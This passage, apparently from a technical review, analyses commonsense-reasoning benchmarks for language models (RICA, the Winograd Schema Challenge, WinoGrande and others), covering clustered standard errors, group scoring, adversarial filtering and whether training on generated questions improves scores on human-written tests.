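| 0 | 1.0 | 1,600 | 1.2 points | 51.5–56.4% |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 821 | 1.7 points | 50.5–57.3% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 552 | 2.1 points | 49.8–58.1% |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 333 | 2.7 points | 48.6–59.3% |
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 5.6 points | 43.0–64.8% |

If the items were independent, 53.9% would be clearly above chance. Once r, the correlation between answers to related items, passes about 0.08, the confidence interval includes 50%. Calculating r for RICA would require each model's answer to each statement, but other tests give an idea of its likely size. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found values between 0.09 and 0.20 for 12 recent models on sets of four closely related questions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses 0.1 as an example for safety tests built from templates and paraphrases. With 25 prompts in each group, that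 value reduces the effective sample size to 29% of the actual number of prompts.

The 53.9% is also the highest of 62 scores on the human-curated test that Zhou and colleagues list for different models and amounts of training. The highest of so many scores is usually partly due to luck. RoBERTa-large scored above 50% in all eight of its fine-tuned runs, which suggests there may be a small real gain. But the runs used the same test statements, so they aren't eight independent pieces of evidence.

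With the individual answers, researchers would not have to assume a value for r. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that calculates the clustered standard error directly:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different items i and j from the same group, sᵢ is the score on item i, and s̄ is the average score. When a model tends to be right or wrong on a whole group, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. Miller, who works at the AI company Anthropic, applied the formula to real results. On a set of mathematics questions, each asked in ten languages, the standard error was 1.9 times the simple estimate. On a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, it was three times the simple estimate.

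The products can also be negative, and RICA's balanced sets could make them so. A model that always picks the positive word gets exactly half of every full set right. It would score 50% whichever axioms the annotators had chosen, so its clustered standard error is zero. Apart from RoBERTa-large's, all 53 listed scores on the human-curated test are within 1.2 points of 50%. A single round of guessing on 1,600 items would fall outside that range about a third of the time. The scores may be so close to 50% because the models followed fixed habits whose effects cancel out in the balanced sets. However, Zhou and colleagues averaged over three runs, which also brings scores closer together.

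Clustering hardly affects the main finding, the 35-point difference between RoBERTa-large's scores on the two tests. If r is 0.1, the standard error of that difference is about 2.5 points. Even if the model always got either all of an axiom's statements right or all of them wrong, the standard error would be about 6 points, and the difference would still be far too large to be due to chance.

If the model made no consistent mistakes, the same arithmetic limits how much it could have learned to use. Suppose it applied a share k of the axioms correctly in every wording and guessed on the rest. Its expected score would be k + (1 − k)/2, so k is twice the score minus 1. A score of 51.7% gives about 3%. The upper end of its 95% interval, 55.9% with r at 0.1, gives about 12%, so on these assumptions RoBERTa-large could reliably apply at most about one in eight of the test's axioms. A model that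 knew more but made one of the mistakes in the first table could have had the same score.

Zhou and colleagues measured the human score of 91.7% on 5% of the two tests combined, or about 130 statements, so it is not quite the right comparison for the human-curated test alone. If they drew the statements evenly, about 80 were human-curated. Even if people made all their mistakes on those 80, they got about 86% of them right. People may well have found this test harder than the generated one, because some of its axioms are closer to school science than to everyday experience, such as copper being more ductile than concrete. The first version of the study, which had 60 axioms with 24 statements each and no generated training set, reported a human score of around 85%. That is probably the better benchmark, and it is still more than 30 points above the best model.

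### Scoring related statements together

A stricter way to mark the test avoids much of this ambiguity. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, proposed group scoring, which gives a set of closely related items the score of its worst item:

groupScore(xᵢ) = minⱼ f(xᵢⱼ)

Here xᵢ is a group, xᵢⱼ is item j in that group, and f is the ordinary score. If f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the group earns a point only when every answer is right. Elazar and colleagues argue that failing one item casts doubt on right answers to nearly identical ones. Group scoring also makes it harder to earn points by guessing. With two options, the chance level falls from 50% for single items to 25% for pairs and 1.6% for groups of six.

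In RICA, each of the 12 statements without "not" in the crack example could be paired with its negated version, and a pair counted as right only if both answers are right. Guessing would get 25% of the pairs right. A model that ignores "not" gets one statement right in every pair, so its pair score is zero, as is that of a model that always picks the positive word. A pair score far below 25% is therefore a sign of a consistent mistake. Ordinary accuracy would miss this mistake because both models would score 50%, the same as guessing. Elazar and colleagues found pair scores far below 25% for several models when they tested them, without training, on one set of Winograd sentences, the pronoun puzzles about trophies and suitcases.

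Group scoring reveals a weakness only if the groups include the kind of change the model mishandles. A model that misses opposites but handles negation correctly gets six of these 12 pairs right, which looks better than guessing. Grouping each statement with both its negation and its antonym would reveal this weakness. Elazar and colleagues also point out that group scoring does not remove artifacts. If every item in a group contains a clue to its answer, a model can get the whole group right without common sense.

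Scoring by large groups of statements can be too strict. A model that is right 95% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get all 24 statements right in only 29% of RICA's full sets. People, who average 91.7% on single statements, would do so in about 12% of sets on the same assumption. Zhou and colleagues hold that a model must match people on every statement made from an axiom to count as understanding it. Applying that standard requires a human score for whole groups, but the human score they give is an average over single statements. Scoring by axiom also leaves just 80 results, so the standard error for a score near 50% is almost 6 points.

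### Consistency in current models

Models have improved a lot since RICA, but a model with a high average score can still be inconsistent. Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The variants rename things, reorder clauses or change details of a picture, which can change the right answer.

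Each model answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues then estimated the probability that it would be right on four tries at all four questions in a family, which makes 16 right answers in a row:

family score = Πⱼ C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4)

In this formula, cⱼ is the number of correct answers out of six on question j, and C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from n. A model that is right on 23 of its 24 attempts at a family gets only a third of a point for it, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of the six answers to the missed question avoid the error.

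| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models got 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the lost points came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the other half came from questions it got right only some of the time. RICA's comparison of two word probabilities could not have revealed this inconsistency, because a fixed model gives the same result each time it scores the same sentence.

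These failures are mostly unlike the consistent mistakes in the crack example. Among the top 12 models, most families with any error had errors on only one of the four questions, and failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others. But different models tended to fail the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, and the other three caused few errors.

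*Humanity's First Exam* is not a direct successor to RICA, because only four of its 136 families are classed as commonsense and physical reasoning, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the scores probably understate how reliable the models are on ordinary easy questions. People working alone and without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right. Nobody tested them on the variants or on repeated tries, so there is no human family score to compare with the models' 86%.

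## Training on Winograd-style sentences and testing on the expert-written originals

RICA's human-curated test changed the axioms, the vocabulary and the kinds of rewording at once, so its result is hard to explain. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles, allows a cleaner comparison because the question keeps the same form and mainly the source of the sentences changes. Several groups trained similar models on different sets of Winograd-style sentences and tested them on the same expert-written items. Fine-tuning on 2.4 million automatically generated examples did not change the score, while fine-tuning on about 1,300 student-written examples raised it by almost ten points.

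### A test without a training set

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010. In its best-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large, and "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" refers to the suitcase. Every schema is a pair of sentences like this, with two nouns, a pronoun and one or two special words that change the answer.

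The pairing defeats many simple strategies. A program that always picks the nearer noun gets one sentence of each pair right, and so does any program that relies on a clue outside the special word, because that clue points to the same noun both times. The rules also exclude pairs that word association can solve. For example, a racecar and a school bus make a bad schema if the special word is "fast", because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

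*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the items, managed only about three pairs an hour, and that many promising first sentences had no natural-sounding counterpart. The version that most researchers use has 273 sentences. People get about 92% of them right individually, and 96.5% when three people vote on each answer.

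The designers provided no training set because they saw no point in training a program on Winograd schemas specifically. Anyone who fine-tunes a model for the challenge must get training sentences elsewhere, which makes the 273 items a natural out-of-distribution test. The test is imperfect, because in 2018 Trichelair and colleagues found 37 items that can be solved by word association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" needs to be "repaired", a word that suggests the roof rather than the tree.

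### 2.4 million examples from Wikipedia

*A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a generated dataset called MaskedWiki. The group's program searched English Wikipedia for passages in which the same noun appears twice, hid the second appearance and offered the passage's other nouns as distractors. This produced about 130 million examples, from which the group kept a random 2.4 million. The right answer is always the word the Wikipedia author used, but the passage may not contain enough information to recover it. The group sorted 200 examples by hand to see how often that happened.

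| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable | 8.5% | Two golfers use the same model of putter, and one of the putters gets a nickname. Whose? |
| Hard | 45% | Assia has an abortion soon after somebody's death. The passage has mentioned Plath's suicide. |
| Easy | 45.5% | Is the voice Gaga's or syncopation's? |
| Parsing error | 1% | – |

Nearly half of the examples thus seemed to require some thought, and few were broken. During training, BERT's larger version had to fill the gap, and the group minimised this loss:

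L = −log P(c₁ | s) + α · max(0, log P(c₂ | s) − log P(c₁ | s) + β)

In this loss, s is the passage with its gap, c₁ is the right candidate and c₂ is a wrong one. The first term is ordinary word prediction, and it shrinks as the right candidate becomes more probable. The second term penalizes bad ranking, and it is zero only when the right candidate's log probability is higher than the wrong one's by at least β. With β at 0.2, the right candidate has to be at least about 1.22 times as probable as the wrong one. With α at 20, a tie adds 4 to the loss. The training therefore combined word prediction with ranking, and ranking was much the better of the two methods in Ma and colleagues' experiments.

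For comparison, the group used the Definite Pronoun Resolution set (DPR), an easier collection of Winograd-style sentences written by 30 undergraduates. The group removed six training examples that also appear in the challenge, which left about 1,300.

| Fine-tuning data | Right answers out of 273 | Accuracy | Accuracy without the 37 associative items |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 169 | 61.9% | 60.2% |
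| MaskedWiki | 169 | 61.9% | 59.7% |
| DPR | 195 | 71.4% | 69.9% |
| MaskedWiki, then DPR | 198 | 72.5% | 72.0% |

For a score near 72% on 273 items, the standard error is about 2.7 points. Training on DPR raised the score by 26 items, or about 9.5 points, which is more than twice the standard error of the difference even if we treat the two scores as coming from separate samples. The gain isn't confined to the associative items. The same training also improved the smaller version of BERT by 6 points and the first GPT by 12.

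The model trained on both MaskedWiki and DPR got three more items right than the model trained on DPR alone. Even if the two models disagreed on only those three items, the case most favourable to MaskedWiki, the difference would be weak evidence, because three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four. They probably disagreed on more items, which would make the evidence weaker still. The 72.5% score, a record at the time, therefore doesn't show that the generated examples helped.

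There is one hint that the generated data helps. Training on MaskedWiki alone raised BERT's score from 65.8% to 71.2% on WNLI, a set of about 145 other schemas recast as true-or-false questions. This was nearly as much as DPR raised it. The gain amounts to about eight questions, and always answering "false" would score 65.1%.

### A closer match to the test

MaskedWiki may have failed partly because its passages don't look much like pronoun puzzles. When the same team checked 100 of them, only seven read naturally with a pronoun in the gap. Kocijan, Camburu and colleagues (2019), in *WikiCREM*, tried to fix this by hiding only repeated personal names, and 63 of 100 examples passed the check. They also trained a control model on Wikipedia passages of the same length, with the same loss, but they hid a random word and used a random word from the vocabulary as the distractor.

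| Test | BERT | Random-word control | WikiCREM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 273 challenge items | 61.9% | 59.3% | 63.4% |
| DPR test items | 59.8% | 59.2% | 67.4% |
| WinoBias, harder type | about 61% | about 53% | about 65% |
| WinoBias, easier type | about 76% | about 65% | about 95% |

The control did no better than untrained BERT on any of these tests, so the loss and the shorter passages can't explain WikiCREM's gains. Choosing between two names from the same passage seems to have mattered. The model improved most on the easier type of sentence in WinoBias, a set of sentences about people in different occupations. In that type, the sentence structure indicates the answer, as when an accountant meets a janitor and wishes her well. Accuracy rose by about 19 points there, by about 4 on the harder type and by four items on the challenge itself. BERT apparently learned a lot from the generated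 examples about how English refers back to people, and much less about the everyday facts that the experts' items depend on.

Training on WikiCREM before DPR did not clearly improve on training with DPR alone. In the second study, the combination scored 71.8% on the challenge, 13 items more than DPR alone (67.0%). But DPR alone had scored 71.4% in the first study, only one item fewer than the combination. The second study held out a tenth of the DPR training examples for validation (choosing the best version of a model during training), whereas the first used DPR's test items. That change may account for much of the 12-item difference between the two baselines.

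MaskedWiki also lacks paired sentences, and Kocijan and colleagues tested whether that matters. They fine-tuned the MaskedWiki model on half of DPR, chosen in two ways. The model scored 66.3% on the challenge when trained on one sentence from each pair, and 70.3% when trained on both sentences from half the pairs. The difference is 11 items, about one standard error if we treat the scores as separate samples, so it only suggests that pairs help.

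The version without pairs described about twice as many situations, so it should have been the better source of everyday facts, yet it did worse. If that difference is real, it suggests that the pairs helped by teaching the model how to do the task. When two sentences differ by one word and have opposite answers, the model has to use that word to get both right.

### WinoGrande, a large set that people wrote

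For *WINOGRANDE* (2019), Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues paid crowd workers 40 cents for each pair of Winograd-style sentences they wrote. To keep the subjects varied, each pair had to include a word from a randomly chosen WikiHow article. Three other workers then tried each question. The researchers kept the 68% that those workers answered correctly and found unambiguous, but could not answer from the words around the gap alone, which left 53,000 questions.

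The next step was adversarial filtering, which removes the questions that a simple program finds easy. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, set those aside, and used it to convert the remaining 47,000 into embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the network represents a text. They then repeated this procedure:

1. Train 64 linear classifiers, each on a different random 10,000 questions, to predict the answer from the embedding alone.
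2. For each question, count how often the classifiers that had not trained on it got it right.
3. Remove up to 500 of the questions with the highest scores, provided the classifiers were right at least 75% of the time.
4. Stop when fewer than 500 questions qualify.

The filter removed one pair of sentences about a monkey that loved the balls but ignored the blocks because he found them "exciting" in one sentence and "dull" in the other. A classifier can match the positive word with the thing the monkey loved and ignore everything else. The filter kept a pair in which the classifier has to decide whether Robert, who woke at nine, or Samuel, who woke at six, had less time to get ready for school.

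About 12,000 questions remained after filtering, including all those used for testing. The researchers put the removed questions back into the training data, for a total of about 44,000. The larger version of RoBERTa then scored 79.1% on the filtered test, compared with 94.0% for people. They also tested RoBERTa on other datasets after training it on WinoGrande or DPR.

| Test | Items | Trained on DPR | Trained on WinoGrande | People |
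|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd challenge | 273 | 83.1% | 90.1% | 96.5% |
| Pronoun problems from books and other texts (PDP) | 80 | 86.3% | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| Pronoun problems from web text (KnowRef) | 1,269 | 84.2% | 85.6% | 92.0% |

The gain on the Winograd Schema Challenge is 19 items, or about 2.4 standard errors. The gain on PDP is one item, and the gain on KnowRef is within sampling error. Training on WinoGrande also transferred to DPR, where the model scored 92.5%, slightly more than the 91.7% for a model trained on DPR's own examples.

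The result on COPA is harder to attribute to practice with pronouns, because COPA asks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. A model trained on 400 COPA questions scored 86.4%, and training it on WinoGrande first raised the score to 90.6%. Sakaguchi and colleagues took this as a sign that WinoGrande can transfer commonsense knowledge, but they also warned that the high scores might reflect artifacts in the older tests.

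In their experiments, RoBERTa scored 74.7% on the filtered test after training on about 10,000 of the questions, chosen at random, but only at chance after training on the 9,000 that had survived the filter. The reason is unclear. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) reports a suspicion that the model had learned to exploit a bias in the full set. The test questions would then have to contain that bias too, although the filter is meant to remove such patterns. The filter may instead have removed the clearest examples and left too few for RoBERTa to learn the task.

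### Scores on pairs and on sentences with missing text

Elazar and colleagues retrained the WinoGrande model and got 89.7% on single challenge sentences (244 of 272), but only 79.4% when both sentences of a pair had to be right (108 of 136). The 28 wrong answers were in 28 different pairs, so the model got exactly one sentence wrong in each failed pair. Since the two sentences have opposite answers, it must have chosen the same noun in both. The special word therefore made no difference to its choice in about a fifth of the pairs.

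The ten-point drop is about what we would expect if the model's errors fell at random. On that assumption, a model that gets 89.7% of sentences right would get about 80% of pairs right, and a person who gets 92% of sentences right would get about 85% of pairs right.

Elazar and colleagues ran two more tests to look for artifacts. In the first, they deleted both nouns, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". In the second, they kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. Without the missing text, it should have done no better than guessing, which gets 25% of pairs right. They trained the model in two ways, once with a new output layer for choosing an answer and once with RoBERTa's original word-prediction layer.

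| Challenge sentences | New output layer, pairs right | Word-prediction layer, pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 79.4% | 80.9% |
| Without the two nouns | 40.4% | 29.8% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 33.9% | 22.3% |

With the new layer, the model did clearly better than guessing on the damaged sentences, so the challenge does contain artifacts that a model can use. The model got the trophy pair right in both tests, but it may have memorised the sentence, which appears on many websites, including at least two in a web archive from the period of RoBERTa's training data.

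The second column weakens the case that artifacts explain the high score. With the word-prediction layer, the model's pair scores on the damaged sentences were close to guessing, although it still got about 60% of those sentences right individually. On the complete sentences, it did just as well as it had without that layer, getting 80% of pairs right. Most of that score therefore depended on reading the whole sentence.

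### The argument that training can teach a format but not the facts

Elazar and colleagues' main objection to WinoGrande's transfer scores is that there are far too many commonsense facts for any training set to contain more than a small part of them. One item in the challenge depends on knowing that a steel ball can crash through a table. A model might learn the relevant fact from a WinoGrande training sentence that says a steel property was harder than a wooden one, but it would not learn anything about styrofoam from that sentence. They conclude that a training set should teach only the format of the task and that the knowledge has to come from elsewhere, such as pre-training. They also conclude that a high score after training on 40,000 examples is a poor measure of general common sense.

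The researchers tested models without fine-tuning to find out what the models had learned from pre-training. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun, hid the special word, and checked whether the model gave "large" or "small" the higher probability in "the trophy is too ___".

| Model, without fine-tuning | Challenge, single | Challenge, pairs | WinoGrande, single | WinoGrande, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
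| BERT-large | 61.4% | 23.9% | 55.6% | 12.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 73.9% | 47.8% | 54.9% | 12.5% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 78.8% | 57.6% | 58.7% | 20.8% |

The researchers' description of these models as performing at random seems too strong. They rely on the WinoGrande scores because the challenge has more artifacts, but ALBERT got more than twice as many challenge pairs right as guessing would, and it still got 54.8% after they left out the associative items. The WinoGrande pair scores are also lower than guessing would produce, which suggests a consistent preference for one of the two words that can hide knowledge the model has.

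Their second piece of evidence is how slowly the models improved with training. They split WinoGrande afresh and trained on up to 16,000 examples.

| Training examples | RoBERTa, single | RoBERTa, pairs | ALBERT, single | ALBERT, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.8% | 10.2% | 58.2% | 19.9% |
| 500 | 49.7% | 14.2% | 60.1% | 32.4% |
| 2,000 | 49.7% | 16.4% | 62.9% | 53.3% |
| 8,000 | 50.4% | 39.3% | 67.4% | 55.4% |
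| 16,000 | 60.4% | 53.1% | 76.8% | 64.2% |

RoBERTa's slow start is partly due to how it was trained. Sakaguchi and colleagues tried several training settings, kept the best of ten runs, and got it to about 67% on single sentences with 2,600 examples, while Elazar and colleagues used one group of settings throughout. But even in the better-tuned runs, going from 10,000 to 41,000 examples added only about 4 points, and Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated that RoBERTa would need more than 118,000 to match people.

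ALBERT improved suddenly at around 500 examples instead of learning slowly. Elazar and colleagues leave the question open, but they offer a possible explanation that differs from their main one. Common sense may consist of knowledge, such as the fact that steel is hard, and the ability to reason with that knowledge. ALBERT may have stored some of the knowledge in pre-training and needed only a little more training to reason with it.

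In their results, ALBERT's pair score rose by 33 points between 100 and 2,000 training examples, but its accuracy on single sentences rose by less than 5. If both scores cover the same sentences, ALBERT gave different answers to the two sentences in 23% of pairs at the start of that range and in 81% at the end. In about a third of the pairs with different answers at the end, both answers were wrong. This suggests that ALBERT first learned that the special word changes the answer, which is closer to format than to knowledge of the world. It took longer to learn which way the answer changes, and single-sentence accuracy rose by another 14 points between 2,000 and 16,000 examples.

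The transfer results fit the view that pre-training supplies most of the facts. DPR has fewer than 2,000 sentences, so it can't contain many of the facts behind the 273 challenge items. Yet RoBERTa got 83% of those items right after training on DPR. BERT, which had similar DPR training but much less pre-training, got about 71%. Replacing DPR with WinoGrande, more than 20 times as large, added only 7 points to RoBERTa's score.

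This supports the first half of Elazar and colleagues' argument but counts against the second, that the models acquired little or no commonsense ability in pre-training and picked up much of it in fine-tuning. If a training set is too small to supply the facts, as they argue, a model that goes on to solve 80% of the experts' pairs must have had many of those facts before fine-tuning. Artifacts and memorised sentences can account for some of the score, but probably not most of it. Given the last 7 points and the gain on COPA, WinoGrande may also have taught some facts or some general skill.

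### Larger models

Later models passed the challenge without any of this training. Kocijan and colleagues, in their history of the challenge, report that GPT-3 scored 88.3% on the 273 items and 77.7% on WinoGrande with no fine-tuning. RoBERTa, a model about 500 times smaller, needed 40,000 training examples to reach a similar WinoGrande score, 79.1%. By 2021, a model had reached 91.3% on WinoGrande after fine-tuning on it and several other commonsense datasets. Kocijan and colleagues consider the challenge beaten, but don't think that solving it demonstrates general common sense. They also point out that Elazar and colleagues' criticism concerns models trained on Winograd-style sentences, so it doesn't apply to GPT-3.

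GPT-3's score shows that a model with enough pre-training can do well on the experts' items without Winograd-style training. It is less certain how much of the score reflects reasoning about new sentences, because the items have been online for years and GPT-3's training text included some of them. RedPajama, a public collection of training text, contains 58% of the items.

Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, tested for memorisation by rewording sentences so that the gap comes at the end. The accuracy of Llama 2, a 2023 model with up to 70 billion parameters, fell from 88% to 66% on 100 challenge items and from 79% to 70% on 100 WinoGrande test items, whose answers are not public. Memorisation would produce a larger drop on the more widely published test, as happened here. But the researchers also changed the scoring from the words after the inserted noun in the original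 sentences to the noun itself in the reworded ones, so a model's general preference for one noun could now affect its answer. The rewording and the scoring may each have caused part of the drop.

None of these results measures what fine-tuning on generated sentences would add to a large model. Measuring this would require testing the same model with and without the fine-tuning, on schemas it cannot have seen. Such schemas may exist, since Davis wrote 60 more in 2015 and had not published them as of 2022.

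## Cases where generated questions improved scores on human-written benchmarks

Some generated data has raised scores on human-written tests, although MaskedWiki's 2.4 million examples did not improve BERT's score on the experts' Winograd sentences. In the clearest case, RoBERTa-large went from 45.0% to 67.4% on CommonsenseQA after training on questions a program had made from knowledge bases, and it also improved on four other benchmarks. The same model stayed near 50% on RICA's human-curated statements, so the difference must come from the training or the tests.

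### Training on 692,000 generated questions

The questions came from Ma and colleagues' generator, which turns triples into questions with three options. It made 535,000 training questions from ATOMIC and 157,000 from ConceptNet, WordNet (a database of word meanings) and Wikidata (a database of facts linked to Wikipedia). A fifth source, Visual Genome, which describes the contents of photographs, supplied extra wrong options. One ATOMIC question reads "Robin takes the fifth. As a result, Robin wanted to", and the options are to go to the cinema, to withhold information and to hear what they think.

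The program dropped any question whose answer repeated a word from the question. For sources other than ATOMIC, it also dropped rare terms and proper names and kept only 14 kinds of relation.

An option's score S is the average log probability of the words in the question and option together, and training minimises this ranking loss:

L = (1/m) Σᵢ max(0, η − S* + Sᵢ)

Here m is the number of options, S* is the score of the right one, and the sum runs over the distractors. The loss is zero when the right option's score exceeds every distractor's by at least the margin η. A later study with the same loss set η to 1, which means the words have to be about 2.7 times as probable on average with the right option as with a distractor. The model answers test questions using the same score, so it needs no new output layer.

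Ma and colleagues tested the model on five benchmarks without using any of the benchmarks' training questions. The five were CommonsenseQA, WinoGrande, SocialIQA (people's motives and reactions), PIQA (everyday physical tasks) and aNLI (which of two events better explains how a story got from its beginning to its end). The table gives RoBERTa-large's accuracy before and after training on all the generated questions, and its accuracy when fine-tuned instead on each benchmark's own training set.

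| Benchmark | Options | Before | After | Benchmark's own training set | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 45.0% | 67.4% | 78.5% | 88.9% |
| SocialIQA | 3 | 47.3% | 63.2% | 76.6% | 86.9% |
| aNLI | 2 | 65.5% | 70.5% | 85.6% | 91.4% |
| PIQA | 2 | 67.6% | 72.4% | 79.2% | 94.9% |
| WinoGrande | 2 | 57.5% | 60.9% | 79.3% | 94.1% |

Training on the generated questions closed two-thirds of the gap between the untrained model and the model trained on the benchmark's own training set on CommonsenseQA, and about a sixth of it on WinoGrande. The WinoGrande gain of 3.4 points is also the least certain. With 1,267 test questions, it is less than two standard errors if we treat the two scores as separate samples.

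The large version of GPT-2 gained less than RoBERTa-large, although it has about twice as many parameters. It improved by about 8 points on average on CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA, and by only 1 point on the other three benchmarks.

### What the model learned from the questions

The two benchmarks with the largest gains, CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA, share sources with the training questions. CommonsenseQA was built from ConceptNet and SocialIQA from ATOMIC, and SocialIQA's questions follow nine templates that match ATOMIC's nine relations. Ma and colleagues left out the parts of ATOMIC behind SocialIQA's test questions, so the model trained on many similar facts but not on those exact ones.

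RoBERTa-large gained an average of 19 points on these two benchmarks and 4.4 on the others. Part of that difference comes from the number of answer options, because a two-option test leaves less room above chance. As a share of the distance from chance to a perfect score, the average gains are 26% and 9%, which is still about a threefold difference.

But shared facts are only part of the explanation. Ma and colleagues compared ranking training with hidden-word training, which amounts to reading the facts as plain text, on all five benchmarks. The table shows the change from the untrained model, in percentage points.

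| Training | CommonsenseQA | SocialIQA | aNLI | PIQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC as text | −1.2 | +6.6 | −2.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| ATOMIC as questions | +19.2 | +15.8 | +5.3 | +4.5 | +2.1 |
| ConceptNet and similar sources as text | +12.3 | +2.0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | +1.9 |
| ConceptNet and similar sources as questions | +22.9 | +7.5 | +4.5 | +4.4 | +1.9 |

Training on each source as text helped a lot only on the benchmark that shares its content, as we would expect if the model had learned facts. In the other eight combinations of source and benchmark, the average change was −0.5 points. Training on either source as questions helped on every benchmark. The choice of source changed the score by only 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA, but it mattered more on SocialIQA, where the gain from ATOMIC was twice the gain from the other source. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come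 from learning to rank answers, and less from the facts.

Tests with different amounts of training data support the same conclusion. In *A Study of Zero-shot Adaptation with Commonsense Knowledge*, Zhang, Ilievski and colleagues (2022) generated a similar set of questions and trained models on random samples of it. RoBERTa-large averaged 66.8% on the five benchmarks after training on 5% of the questions, the same as Ma and colleagues' model. Its PIQA score rose from about 68% to 71% with 1% of the questions (probably about 9,000, judging by the number of training steps) and to 72% with 5%, but fell to 67% with the full set.

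Just 1% of the questions produced nearly three-quarters of the gain on PIQA, which suggests that the gain did not come mainly from new facts. A larger model, T5-3b, with almost 3 billion parameters, did benefit from more data. Its average score rose by about 7 points between the 5% and 33% samples. It may have had room for more facts, but it also had to learn to answer in a new way, by producing "true" or "false" for each option, whereas RoBERTa's training resembled its pre-training.

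### Harder distractors and doubtful answers

Random distractors are often too easy to reject, so Ma and colleagues tried three ways of making the questions harder. The first was to choose distractors with embeddings similar to the right answer's, and the second was to choose distractors similar to the question. Both methods limited the similarity to avoid paraphrases of the right answer. The third kept random distractors but applied adversarial filtering, which was also used for WinoGrande. The table gives RoBERTa-large's average accuracy on the five benchmarks.

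| Distractors | Trained on ATOMIC questions | Trained on questions from ConceptNet and similar sources |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 66.0% | 64.8% |
| Similar to the right answer | 65.5% | 65.0% |
| Similar to the question | 61.4% | 61.0% |
| Random, with adversarial filtering | 59.1% | 63.2% |
| No training | 56.6% | 56.6% |

None of the three methods clearly beat choosing distractors at random. When distractors were similar to the question, the model probably learned to pick the option least like the question, as Ma and colleagues suspected. Adversarial filtering harmed the ATOMIC questions most. A model trained on the filtered questions scored 46.4% on CommonsenseQA, barely above its untrained score.

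Ma and colleagues read the questions that the filter kept and found that many had a distractor that was also correct. The filter keeps questions that classifiers get wrong, so it tends to keep those with more than one correct answer. WinoGrande had some protection against this because crowd workers checked its questions before filtering. The filter also discarded about four-fifths of the generated questions, but the smaller training set is unlikely to be the main problem, given how well RoBERTa-large did with 5% of a similar set.

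Zhang and colleagues saw an even larger loss when they trained RoBERTa-large on the 5% of questions where the untrained model gave the right answer the lowest probability. It averaged 44.0%, 12.6 points below its untrained score, and was close to guessing on CommonsenseQA. Unfair questions may explain part of this loss. The selection also makes the right answer nearly always an option the model rated unlikely, so training on these questions may teach it to go against what it learned in pre-training.

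The ordinary questions were also far from perfect. Ma and colleagues had five researchers answer 50 questions from ATOMIC and 50 from the other sources, with three people answering each question.

| | ATOMIC questions | Questions from ConceptNet and similar sources |
|---|---|---|
| People | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| RoBERTa-large, untrained | 45.9% | 64.5% |
| GPT-2-large, untrained | 43.2% | 69.5% |
| Guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% |

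Ma and colleagues took this as evidence that the questions were easier for people than for models. It also means people disagreed with the stored answer about a fifth of the time, either because they made a mistake or because the question was unfair. This estimate is rough because each group had only 50 questions. The model still improved on human-written benchmarks after training on such questions, so generated data can be useful even when many of its answers are doubtful.

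### Which test questions became easier

Zhang and colleagues also looked for features of a test question that predict a gain. They divided PIQA's questions into quarters by how many words their two answers share. These are RoBERTa-large's scores before and after training on the 5% sample.

| Similarity of the two answers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 53.6% | 60.3% | +6.7 |
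| Second quarter | 63.9% | 72.4% | +8.5 |
| Third quarter | 71.9% | 76.5% | +4.6 |
| Highest quarter | 80.9% | 80.4% | −0.5 |

The training helped most when the answers had few words in common and did not help when they were nearly the same. The answers in the generated questions also tend to have few words in common, since random distractors rarely share words with the right answer. Each quarter has only about 460 questions, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain. The top quarter also had less room for improvement.

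Vocabulary overlap did not predict the gains. The researchers scored each test question by how rare its answers' words were in the generated data, averaging 1/f, where f is a word's frequency in that data. They split the questions into quarters by this score, and the gains were 6.3, 2.2, 5.0 and 5.9 points, with no clear trend. This measure is narrow because it covers only single words and ignores whether a test question shares a sentence pattern or an underlying fact with the training questions.

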